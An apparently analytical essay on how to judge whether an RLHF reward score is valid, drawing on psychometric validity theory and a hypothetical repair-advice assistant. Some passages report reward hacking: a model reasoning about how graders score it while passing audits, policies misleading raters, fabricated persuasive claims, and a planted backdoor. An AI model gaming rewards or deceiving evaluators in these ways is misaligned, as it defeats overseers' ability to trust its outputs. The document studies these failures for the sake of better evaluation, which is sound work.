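An audit measure avoids some of this problem by checking facts that persuasive writing can't change. The company could check whether a replacement part named in an answer exists, whether the answer says to shut off the water first, and whether the finished repair holds. Like the audit tests used with schools, these measures are most useful if they cover what the training score leaves out. But they can detect only the faults that someone thought to check for.

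Even a broad set of audits can miss a serious change. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) quotes a study of a frontier-scale model whose reasoning was often about how graders would score it. That model looked as well aligned as the checkpoint it was trained from on a standard automated audit and many other evaluations. The citation paper reports a similar result from its own audit of open models with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

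Having the trained policy audit its own answers is risky. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested whether checkpoints of a model trained to persuade could recognize fabricated claims from its arguments. Later checkpoints made more errors on the same set of claims. The model also made more errors when the prompt put it back in the role of persuader than when it was asked directly. A developer who wants an automated auditor should therefore use a model that hasn't gone through the same training.

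### When an audit becomes a target

If the company uses an audit to decide which checkpoint to keep, it is selecting for high audit results, and the simplest consequence is that the chosen checkpoint's result will tend to be too high. Suppose the company repeats its 400-question test on 20 checkpoints that are all equally good. By luck, the highest-rated one will look about 0.07 standard deviations better than it is, which is more than the difference between the two checkpoints above. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new questions corrects this.

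New questions don't help if the audit has a consistent bias. If tradespeople tend to overrate confident answers, the company will tend to keep checkpoints that sound confident, and the same tradespeople will overrate those checkpoints' answers to new questions too. The bound for best-of-n also applies here. If each of 20 candidates has at most a 1% chance of being a version that fools the raters, the chance of choosing such a version is at most 20%. An audit used a few times therefore loses much less value than one used hundreds of times.

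Ono and colleagues chose the settings for each method by measuring win rates with the same gold model they used for their final results. This is reasonable for comparing methods, since all of them had the same advantage. But the results are probably somewhat better than a developer without a gold model could achieve.

The company can keep two audits, one to use freely during training and one to keep sealed until it has chosen a version to release. The sealed audit should have new questions and different raters, and preferably a different team should run it. If the chosen version fails and the company goes back to training, the audit is no longer fully sealed. If a worthless version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tries five of them has a 23% chance that at least one will pass.

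The company should therefore record how often it has used each audit and replace the questions after a failure. Neal's proposal to change the content of high-stakes school tests every year follows the same reasoning. These steps don't end the regress completely, since someone still has to decide whether the sealed audit measures the right thing. But a small, rarely used audit can be more expensive and thorough than a score computed for every answer.

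### Real use and a controlled comparison

The company could give the new version to a random group of users, leave the others with the old one, and ask everyone a week later whether the repair worked. This is the most direct evidence about benefits and side effects, because none of the measures above shows what happens in users' homes. It is also slow, and it exposes users to any problems the earlier checks missed.

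Such a trial needs to be large. To detect a rise in successful repairs from 60% to 63% reliably, the company needs replies from about 4,100 people in each group. If one user in ten replies, it needs about 41,000 users in each group. People whose repairs failed may also be less likely to reply. Clicks and thumbs-up ratings are easier to collect, but they may share the errors of the training signal, as in the GPT-4o case.

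Even when a policy does well in real use, the reward score may not be the cause. A policy can also improve through training on relevant questions or by settling on a consistent format. To separate these effects, the company can train several copies of the starting policy on the same questions with the same method and different rewards. Suppose the repair score raises ratings by 0.35 standard deviations, a reward for length alone raises them by 0.20, and further training on good answers written by tradespeople raises them by 0.30. The gain from the repair score is then 0.15 larger than the gain from length alone and only 0.05 larger than the gain from training on the tradespeople's answers, which is simpler and needs no reward model.

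The company should measure each of these gains over several runs, because identical training can turn out differently with a different random seed. For ordinary reinforcement learning on one small policy, Ono and colleagues report an average win rate of 21.0% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Two single runs of the same recipe could easily differ by 8 points. Testing one checkpoint is enough to judge that checkpoint, but to claim that its training recipe works, the company has to repeat the recipe, because extra ratings of one policy don't show how much results vary between runs.

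A controlled comparison gives the strongest evidence about cause, but its results are only as valid as the measure used to evaluate the policies. If the time-limited raters in Wen and colleagues' study had judged such a comparison, they might well have chosen the policy that was most effective at misleading them.

### Methods that detect or limit exploitation

Researchers have also developed training methods that make reward hacking easier to notice or less likely. These methods can improve a developer's chances of success without necessarily providing evidence that training succeeded.

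Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Its training penalizes information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. The researchers recorded where the starting policy's answers lie in this compressed space, then used Mahalanobis distance to measure how far later answers fall outside the usual range. This distance accounts for how much answers normally vary in each direction, so a shift of 0.5 is minor where they typically vary by 1 but large where they typically vary by 0.1.

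One test for reward hacking measures how far an answer lies from the starting policy's answers and flags it if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. In ordinary RLHF, the share of flagged answers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4 separately labeled answers as hacked if they were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off the subject. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the hacked answers lay much further from the starting policy's answers than normal ones did. Stopping training when the flags increased produced better answers, as judged by GPT-4, than training to the end or using a KL penalty.

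These flags are evidence that the policy has begun to write unusual answers, which is a good reason to have people read those answers, but they don't show that the answers are worse. If the repair assistant learned to ask which model of boiler the user has before giving advice, its answers might look unusual and be much better. The flags could also miss a bad answer that looks normal, such as a well-written one with an invented part number. GPT-4's labels covered only three familiar kinds of hacking, and the pattern was not reliable in an ordinary reward model.

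Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. On a measure where chance is 50%, it scored 99.3% for a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when triggered, but it did no better than chance on the misleading outputs that arose from ordinary RLHF. Before relying on a detector, a developer should therefore test it on faults that nobody planted.

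Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a penalty during training, so that the policy avoids unusual answers. This often produced better policies. But a low number of flags after such training is weak evidence, because the penalty was designed to keep it low. A developer has to choose whether to use the distance mainly to detect unusual answers or as part of the training target.

Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, limits updates that a small error in the score could reverse. In the kind of reinforcement learning they studied, the policy writes several answers to a prompt. Training makes an answer more probable if its score is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. A small error can therefore make a bad answer more probable by moving its score from just below the average to just above it.

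A reward score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an answer's internal representation. For each answer, SignCert-PO calculates the smallest change in the weights that would move the answer across the average:

radius = |score − average score| / distance from the group's average representation

The method then multiplies the usual update by 1 − ε/radius, where ε sets how large an error in the weights to guard against. Suppose two answers both score 0.4 above average and ε is 0.1. The first is at a distance of 2, so its radius is 0.2 and its multiplier is 0.5. The second is more unusual, at a distance of 8, so its radius is 0.05 and its multiplier is −1. Training therefore makes the second answer less probable, even though its score is above average.

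The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's answer to a human-written one.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
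| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training did badly, and it added almost nothing to the time per update. Another method did better in the second row, reaching 78.3%. With a very weak KL penalty, quality collapsed under both ordinary training and SignCert-PO. Evidence about one set of prompts may also not apply to another. In the same table, ordinary training of Qwen2.5 1.5B more than doubled its win rate on summaries but left the policy worse than before on general instructions.

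Answers with a larger radius agreed with the gold model more often, so the radius gives some indication of which scores to trust. But it measures sensitivity to small changes in the reward model, and a bias can persist through such changes. If annotators consistently preferred longer answers, the reward model would probably still score padded answers higher after small changes, and SignCert-PO would leave those updates almost unchanged.

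A third approach is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. The company could have tradespeople compare 1,000 pairs from the current checkpoint, add the results to its data, and continue training with the new reward model. These comparisons are good evidence about the old reward model's accuracy because it wasn't trained on them. For a new model that was trained on them, a close fit is only weak evidence of accuracy, so the company should hold some back to test it. The new reward model also produces a different score, so evidence for the old score doesn't necessarily apply to the new one.

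Ono and colleagues mention a cheaper version by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), which gives more weight to comparisons involving answers that the current policy is likely to produce. Suppose 1% of the company's 50,000 comparisons receive a weight of 50 and the rest receive 0.5. By a standard formula, the reweighted set is about as informative as 2,000 equally weighted comparisons. The company also can't learn from reweighting about kinds of answers that its data don't contain.

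### What developers have disclosed

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give a detailed account of the checks in one training run at Amazon. They trained an open model in eight stages and put RLHF last because a learned reward is especially easy to exploit, and a late stage gives the policy less time to exploit it. The reward came from an open reward model with a length penalty, and the researchers acknowledge that a higher score did not always mean a better answer.

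During this stage, they tracked average answer length and, every five steps, the reward score on Arena-Hard benchmark prompts. Since the same reward model supplied the training reward, this check could show whether the gain extended to other prompts, but not whether the score was still accurate. For the final results, another company's model, Claude Sonnet 4, compared the answers with those of an older GPT-4. The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Results on the instruction-following and math tests they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

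These checks cover part of the table at the start of this section. The outside judge is a kind of audit measure, and the other benchmarks test for side effects. Monitoring side effects was sensible because Chang and colleagues had found in earlier trials that some sets of training prompts made the model worse at coding and following instructions. But all the checks they report for this stage are automated and don't show whether people would prefer the new answers.

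The creative-writing result also shows why it matters to compare a policy with alternatives as well as with its own starting point. The RLHF stage raised the win rate by 14 points, but another company had already trained the same base model by other means to a higher score on the same test, 60.3%.

*Nemotron-Cascade* reports length and style checks that help explain why a score rose. OpenAI's expert testing and user trial for GPT-4o came closer to real use, but the case shows that a developer can collect stronger kinds of evidence and still weigh them badly. These accounts concern different models and stages of development, so they are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

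### A warrant and its limits

If the early checkpoint passes a sealed audit, the company can defend the claim that 200 updates of Proximal Policy Optimization toward this reward score, with τ at 0.1, improved the current assistant's answers to last year's questions about plumbing, carpentry and appliances, as judged by qualified people. It can also say that thorough checks found no rise in wrong or dangerous advice large enough to outweigh the gain. If the controlled comparison also favors the score, the company can add that training on it worked better than the alternatives it tried.

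This warrant doesn't cover the next 300 updates or the next version of the assistant. The company should write down in advance what would invalidate it.

| What changes | What the company has to do before relying on the score again |
|---|---|
| Training continues past 200 updates | Test each further checkpoint against the last one, as well as against the starting policy |
| The company starts from a new version of the assistant | Measure the score's accuracy on that version's answers and repeat the blind comparison |
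| Many users begin to ask about electrical work | Collect comparisons and run audits on electrical questions |
| The company retrains the reward model or changes the training method | Treat the result as a new use and gather new evidence |
| Quick raters approve more wrong answers than before | Stop relying on their ratings and check more answers thoroughly |
| The company uses the sealed audit to choose between versions | Prepare new questions and find new raters |

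The company will know about some of these changes because it makes them itself, but it will notice others only if someone is looking. A shift toward electrical questions may build up over months, and a rise in persuasive wrong answers looks like growing approval. So the company needs to keep classifying a sample of incoming questions and checking a few dozen answers thoroughly each month, even while the ratings are good.

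## Is validity the right concept for a score used as a target?

The repair company's evidence includes people's ratings, factual audits, a user trial and a comparison with other rewards. Most of it concerns the effects of training rather than measurement in the ordinary sense. Some testing specialists would therefore refuse to call all of it evidence of "validity", and some people who study reinforcement learning doubt that a reward has to measure anything. If they are right, the company may need different evidence, or may not need all the evidence it has.

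### Meaning and use

Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the standard definition of validity conflates what scores mean with whether anyone should use them for a particular purpose. He would keep "validity" for the meaning of scores and call the defense of a use "justification".

A state might require high school students to pass an end-of-course biology test to earn a diploma. If the test's questions match the curriculum, a high score probably shows knowledge of biology, but the match gives the state no further reason to make diplomas depend on the test. If the requirement later persuades more students to stay in school, that supports the requirement, but it doesn't show that the questions match the curriculum. Strong evidence about what the scores mean therefore can't make up for weak evidence about whether to use them for diplomas,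 or vice versa. Cizek thinks this is why nobody has produced the single overall judgment that Messick's definition of validity requires.

He does connect the two questions in one direction, since justifying a use requires scores with a well-supported meaning. He calls it professionally reckless to proceed without one. Justifying a use also requires evidence about consequences, costs, alternatives and fairness. He recommends gathering that evidence with the methods of program evaluation, the field that studies whether programs such as job training schemes are worth running.

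His division fits the repair company's evidence quite well. The 78% agreement with annotators helps show what the score means. The user trial, the cost of the training runs and the comparison with training on tradespeople's answers help justify its use. If the company averaged everything into one grade for "validity", excellent ranking accuracy could keep the grade high even if the advice got worse in the user trial.

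Shepard's *Evaluating test validity* (2016) replied to Cizek and defended the joint definition. Her best argument is that even evidence about what a score means depends on how the score will be used. Suppose a state has just changed its curriculum, and a researcher wants to check whether a test's questions match the curriculum. If the state will use the test to track districts' progress, the researcher should compare the questions with the new curriculum. If the state will use it to withhold diplomas from students who learned under the old curriculum, the researcher should compare them with the old one.

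The same is true of a reward model, because it needs to be accurate on different answers when it is used to train a policy than when it is used to compare existing systems. So the company has to decide how to use the score before it can finish studying what the score means.

Shepard also objects to narrowing the meaning of "validity" after courts and policymakers have been taught to rely on the broad sense. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select people for better jobs. The tests disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company had no evidence that scores were related to performance in those jobs. The court wanted tests to measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". A test publisher would mislead such a court by calling a test valid if the publisher meant only that the test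 measured intelligence.

Even Shepard leaves some aspects of a test's use, such as its cost, out of validity, so she and Cizek agree that a developer has to argue separately that training is worth the money.

Cizek allows one exception to his claim that the results of using a test are not evidence of what its scores mean. In an experiment on packing golf balls, the workers stood very close to the assembly line. The men, who had longer arms on average, were too cramped to work fast and failed more often. Their failures showed that the scores depended on arm length as well as packing speed. Cizek considers such cases rare.

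They are common in reinforcement learning. If a policy starts to pad its answers and its score rises, the developer has learned that the score responds to padding. Training is a rather thorough way to find out what a score responds to, since thousands of updates favor whatever raises it. Cizek's two questions, about the score's meaning and its use, remain distinct, but the company has to return to the meaning after each stretch of training rather than settle it beforehand.

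### What causes a high score?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. A mercury thermometer qualifies because warmer air makes the mercury expand. On this definition, validity is a property of the instrument and doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. In another paper, Borsboom and colleagues explicitly set aside the ethical question of when and how people should use test scores.

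One of the bad reward models from earlier fails the definition's causal condition. It scored answers only on whether they included a safety warning, so correcting the advice in an answer would not have changed its score. The score picked the right answer about 80% of the time, but it would fail the condition at any accuracy. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, quotes Borsboom and colleagues' remark that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size."

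The existence condition is useful too. Whether a repair works when someone follows the advice is a fact, but "helpfulness" may not be a definite attribute if some annotators take it to mean informative and others reassuring. A developer who can't say which attribute the score is supposed to detect should probably choose a narrower one.

The definition gives an odd result once the policy has changed. Suppose a reward score equals the quality of the advice plus 0.1 points per hundred words, and quality and length vary independently.

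| | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread in quality | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Typical spread in length | 50 words | 300 words |
| Share of the variance in scores due to length | 1% | 90% |

Training has removed most of the bad advice, so the answers now vary little in quality but a lot in length. The reward model has not changed. Improving an answer by one point still raises its score by one point, so quality still causes variation in scores, and on a literal reading the reward model is as valid as before. But when two of the trained policy's answers have different scores, the difference is now mostly due to length.

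If both intelligence and practice on similar questions affect scores on an intelligence test, Shepard would expect a validity study to separate their effects. She thinks the definition works only if the attribute accounts for all the variation in scores, which almost never happens in social science. Borsboom and colleagues accept that their concept of validity is narrower than the usual one, and that calling a test valid doesn't imply that it is free of bias or predicts well. The company could follow them and call its reward model valid, but it would then need a separate report on bias, which would contain most of what it needs to know about training.

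Even a perfect measuring instrument can be a poor target. Suppose a landlord has to keep the thermometer in a flat at 20°C. He can heat the flat, or he can put a lamp under the thermometer. The thermometer is valid in Borsboom's sense either way, because warmth causes the reading. If the tenants use the reading as a target, they also need some assurance that the landlord has no easier way to raise it than heating the flat. Similarly, training can raise a reward score by any path that leads to it, while Borsboom's definition concerns only the path from the attribute to the score.

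Freiesleben prefers an older approach from Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who in 1955 defined a construct by its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations with other constructs and with observable things. In one widely used theory of human abilities, for example, reasoning should correlate with working memory. A researcher would write down relations like this before building a reasoning benchmark, then check whether models' scores fit them. Some studies have found that language models score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either the benchmarks are poor or the human theory doesn't fit language models. We can't determine which from a single result, though Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

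His paper is about the capabilities of language models, but the repair company could write a small network for its score:

- Among the assistant's answers, higher scores go with higher ratings from tradespeople.
- Higher scores go with more successful repairs.
- Among answers with equal ratings, scores don't rise with length.
- If someone deletes a necessary step from an answer, its score falls.

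The company would check these relations at every checkpoint. If scores and successful repairs diverged, it would have good reason to suspect the score first, as Freiesleben advises, because training has favored anything that raises the score, including scoring errors.

Only the last item in the list predicts what happens when someone changes an answer. The reward for safety warnings could satisfy the first two items on the starting systems' answers, but it would fail the last one immediately. A network made only of correlations would not reveal that failure. Freiesleben accepts that agreement with a network doesn't meet Borsboom's causal standard, though he notes that real causes should at least produce the expected correlations. For a training target, the company should include as many predictions about changed answers as it can test.

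Some philosophers of science would reverse the order of investigation. In their "validity-first" view, researchers should begin by finding out whether a test serves its purpose in a particular setting. Later, they can build theories to explain several successful tests, and only then consider whether the construct is real. For example, a company can use a customer satisfaction survey to choose improvements, and see whether profits rise, without first establishing that "satisfaction" is a single real quantity.

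If validity belongs to a use of a score, it can change when the context does. Suppose applicants to medical school drop humanities courses for science to raise their admission test scores, and the test becomes a worse guide to who will do well. The evidence supported that use of the test before and no longer does. Anyone who ties validity to the instrument has to explain how the test got worse although nobody altered it. Tying validity to use also allows for measurement that changes what it measures. German foresters once planted and cut forests to make them easier to count and manage, so the forests came to fit the measurements. Training similarly pushes a policy toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

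But under this view, developers still need some way to recognize success. Profit is fairly easy to recognize, while good advice can be hard to tell from advice that merely pleases people. For example, OpenAI's user trial of a GPT-4o update suggested that the update was working. To judge whether a reward score works, a developer needs another measure of the result, and must then ask what that measure's scores mean.

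Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two main approaches as complementary. Causal accounts like Borsboom's define validity, and argument-based accounts explain how people can justify their conclusions. This seems right for reward models, because the causal account gives a developer a demanding hypothesis to test, and an argument shows how much the developer's conclusions depend on it.

### A reward is also a treatment

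The training algorithm uses a reward score directly to change the policy, whereas measuring a patient's blood pressure doesn't lower it. One could therefore compare the score to a drug and judge it by its effects.

Alex Turner made the related argument in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target. He was referring to what the trained system pursues, not the score that a developer sets training up to raise. A dog that gets a treat for sitting may learn to sit without planning to maximize treats. Likewise, reward strengthens whatever processes in the policy led to it, and those need not include any concern for reward. On this view, reward is more a means of shaping behavior than a statement of what is good.

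*Two notions of a goal*, a forum post on Turner's claim, distinguishes the success metric that shapes an agent from the target states that the agent pursues. The two can differ after training ends, because the agent still chooses actions but feedback no longer changes it. Turner's claim remains in dispute. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, another forum post, reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Language models are also trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could in principle strengthen reasoning about how to earn them.

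The company needs evidence about its reward whether or not the policy pursues the score itself. Updates can reinforce any answer that happens to exploit a flaw in the reward, even if the policy wasn't looking for one. A policy that pursues the score may also look for flaws that ordinary answers never reveal, so the company would need more demanding audits.

The comparison with treatment suggests that an inaccurate score might train a policy well, which is a more awkward consequence for validity theory. Suppose only 10% of the answers from the company's assistant include an instruction to check the model number before ordering a part. Repairs succeed 80% of the time with that instruction and 60% without it, because people buy the wrong part. The company now trains the assistant on a reward of one point for including the instruction and nothing for anything else.

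This reward measures quality poorly. It gives most pairs of answers the same score, and with ties broken at random, it picks the successful answer in only 54% of the pairs where exactly one succeeds. But if training raises the share of answers containing the instruction to 95% and changes nothing else, the success rate rises from 62% to 79%. The reward for safety warnings was more accurate but brought no benefit. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result, that training on an inaccurate reward model can still bring fast improvement.

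This looks like a counterexample to Cizek's claim that nobody should use a score without a well-supported meaning. He could reply that the score does have such a meaning, because it shows whether an answer includes a particular instruction. The company's reason for training on it depends on that meaning and on the evidence that the instruction helps. The company would be reckless only if it called the number a helpfulness score and relied on that description. I think this reply works for a reward so simple that anyone can say what it detects, but less well for a learned reward model whose training happens to succeed for reasons nobody understands.

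Much of the validity framework survives if the company treats the reward as a treatment:

| Part of the framework | What becomes of it |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the score ranks answers correctly | Optional, but helpful for choosing which rewards to try |
| A definition of the construct | Still necessary, because the company has to say what would count as a better answer |
| An explanation of the gain | Unnecessary for judging a version that the company has tested, but important for predicting the next one |
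| Consequences and alternatives | The main evidence |
| Validity of the ratings and audits | Still necessary in the full sense, because they have to measure the result |

The last row is the most important. Just as a drug trial needs a sound measure of whether patients recovered, a training trial needs a sound measure of whether the answers improved, and the reward score can't be that measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka noted that interpreting a benchmark score normally depends on the evaluation data being independent of the model, and training on a reward score removes that independence. So a developer may defend a reward purely by its good effects, but can't count a rise in the reward among them.

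The explanation matters because a trial covers only the version and amount of training that the company tested. If the company knows that the model-number instruction prevents wrong purchases, it can predict without running another trial that more training will stop helping once nearly every answer includes the instruction.

Validity theorists had also considered scores that act as treatments before reward models existed. Haertel's indirect uses of testing are one example, and Shepard's classroom tests that are supposed to improve learning are another. Taking such a test is the treatment, and Shepard says validating it must include comparing relevant groups. The objection therefore applies much more to a narrow concept of validity than to a broad one, and people who prefer the narrow concept would simply put the evidence under another heading.

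### Too demanding or too easy?

A concept of validity that includes consequences and alternatives may be too broad to apply. Cizek says that no one has completed the integrated evaluation that the *Standards* seem to require. Freiesleben reports a related complaint from Borsboom and others that if validity depends on every assumption behind every use, it is hard to say where anyone has established it.

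Shepard concedes that complete evaluations are scarce, but she thinks Cizek is wrong to look for them in a single publication, because a research program can complete one over several years. In 1982, for example, a National Research Council panel examined the use of IQ tests to place children in special education classes. It concluded that the placements could be valid only if the classes helped the children, and it drew on research showing that teaching in such classes was often poor and that the label did harm. More evidence about how accurately the tests measured intelligence would not have changed that conclusion.

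Shepard also advises people who can run only one or two studies to test their most important claims and resist using whatever data they already have. The repair company's one study would be a blind comparison of the starting and trained policies. Another benchmark for the reward model would cost less, but would test a claim that is less important to the decision.

Research that takes years is of little use to a developer who replaces a model every few months. Kane's principle is that more ambitious claims need more evidence, so the developer can reduce the burden by claiming less. Suppose the developer's argument for training on the score needs five independent inferences, each 90% likely to hold. The whole argument then has about a 59% chance of holding, while a more modest claim that needs only two of the inferences has an 81% chance.

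The opposite complaint about this flexibility is that a developer can justify any claim, because it chooses the claim, lists the assumptions and decides which ones are doubtful. Brennan (2013), in a commentary on Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, considers the method by far the best current basis for optimism about validation. But a developer can follow every step of the method and still produce a weak argument.

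Kane rejects validity arguments that leave the score's use vague or rely on doubtful assumptions. He also requires the argument to be complete and coherent, so a company's argument fails if it leaves out the answers that training will produce.

These standards don't supply a theory of the construct. Freiesleben argues that Messick and Kane offer limited help in working out what a complex construct is, and notes that Kane thinks conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. A company could write a validity argument about "helpfulness" and never discover that its annotators disagree about what the word means. The company needs an account of what makes repair advice good, which tradespeople are better placed to give than validity theorists.

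Narrowing a claim can also become a way of cheating. Freiesleben and Zezulka sensibly include narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence as the last step of their method, but the company could keep narrowing until it claimed only that these tradespeople, in one week, preferred the new answers to these 400 questions. That claim would be nearly certain, but it would give the company no reason to release anything. To justify releasing the assistant, the company needs a claim about the questions that users will ask next month. If the evidence doesn't support a claim that broad, the company should say that it has no justification for the use yet.

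The method doesn't force a developer to be this honest. Cizek worries that, without systematic standards for justifying uses, the loudest and best-funded people decide which uses of a test are legitimate. That worry applies fairly strongly to companies that train, evaluate and sell the same model. Writing down the claim before the trial, as the repair company did, removes one opportunity to cheat, and having outsiders choose and test the weakest assumptions would remove more.

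### One reward model, several reports

Suppose the repair company has to report on its training run, in which ratings rose over the first 200 updates and showed no visible gain after that, and that padding an answer still raises its score. The company's report would depend on whose view of validity it followed.

| Position | What the company reports | What it may call valid |
|---|---|---|
| Shepard and Kane | One argument from the score to the decision, with evidence for each step | Training on the score for 200 updates, but not for 500 |
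| Cizek | One report on what the score means, and another on whether training on it is justified | Only the interpretation of the score |
| Borsboom and colleagues | Whether better advice causes higher scores, with bias and accuracy in a separate report | The reward model, as a measure of a named attribute |
| Freiesleben | Which expected relations held before and after training | The score as a measure of good advice, as the network defines it |
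| Validity-first | Whether training improved answers in this setting, leaving theory for later | This use in this setting |
| Reward as a treatment | The effects of 200 and 500 updates, compared with other training | The ratings and audits used to judge the result |

These positions could all lead the company to keep the version after 200 updates. The company could not, under any of them, cite 78% accuracy as proof that training worked, or ignore the padding. For that decision, Cizek's "justified" and Shepard's "valid" differ only in wording. Even specialists have had to work on the vocabulary. Folger, Bostic and Krupa (2023), in *Defining Test-Score Interpretation, Use, and Claims*, used a Delphi study, which surveys experts in several rounds, to help define those three terms.

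The disagreement matters in practice if the company finds a reward that improves answers in a trial but doesn't know what the score detects. Cizek would tell the company not to use the score until it has evidence for what the score means. Someone who sees the reward as a treatment could accept the trained policy if the trial was good and the audits were thorough. I lean toward accepting that policy but requiring another trial before the company reuses the reward on the next version. The good result is evidence about the policy the company tested, and without knowing why the reward worked, the company has little reason to expect it to work again.

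The positions also differ on which experiment to run first. If the company could afford only one small experiment before training, a follower of Borsboom would edit answers to see whether better advice raises the score, while a follower of the treatment view would run a short training trial. For the reward based on safety warnings, the editing experiment would be cheaper and would expose the fault immediately. For the model-number reward, it would show that most improvements in the advice leave the score unchanged, and the company might abandon a reward that would have helped.

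The choice of word matters more when people outside the company read the report. A customer who reads "validated reward model" will probably conclude that the assistant gives good advice. Under Borsboom's definition, the phrase would mean only that better advice causes higher scores, and under Cizek's, only that the scores mean what the company says they mean. The company would do better to leave out "validated" and state the limited claim that its trial supports.
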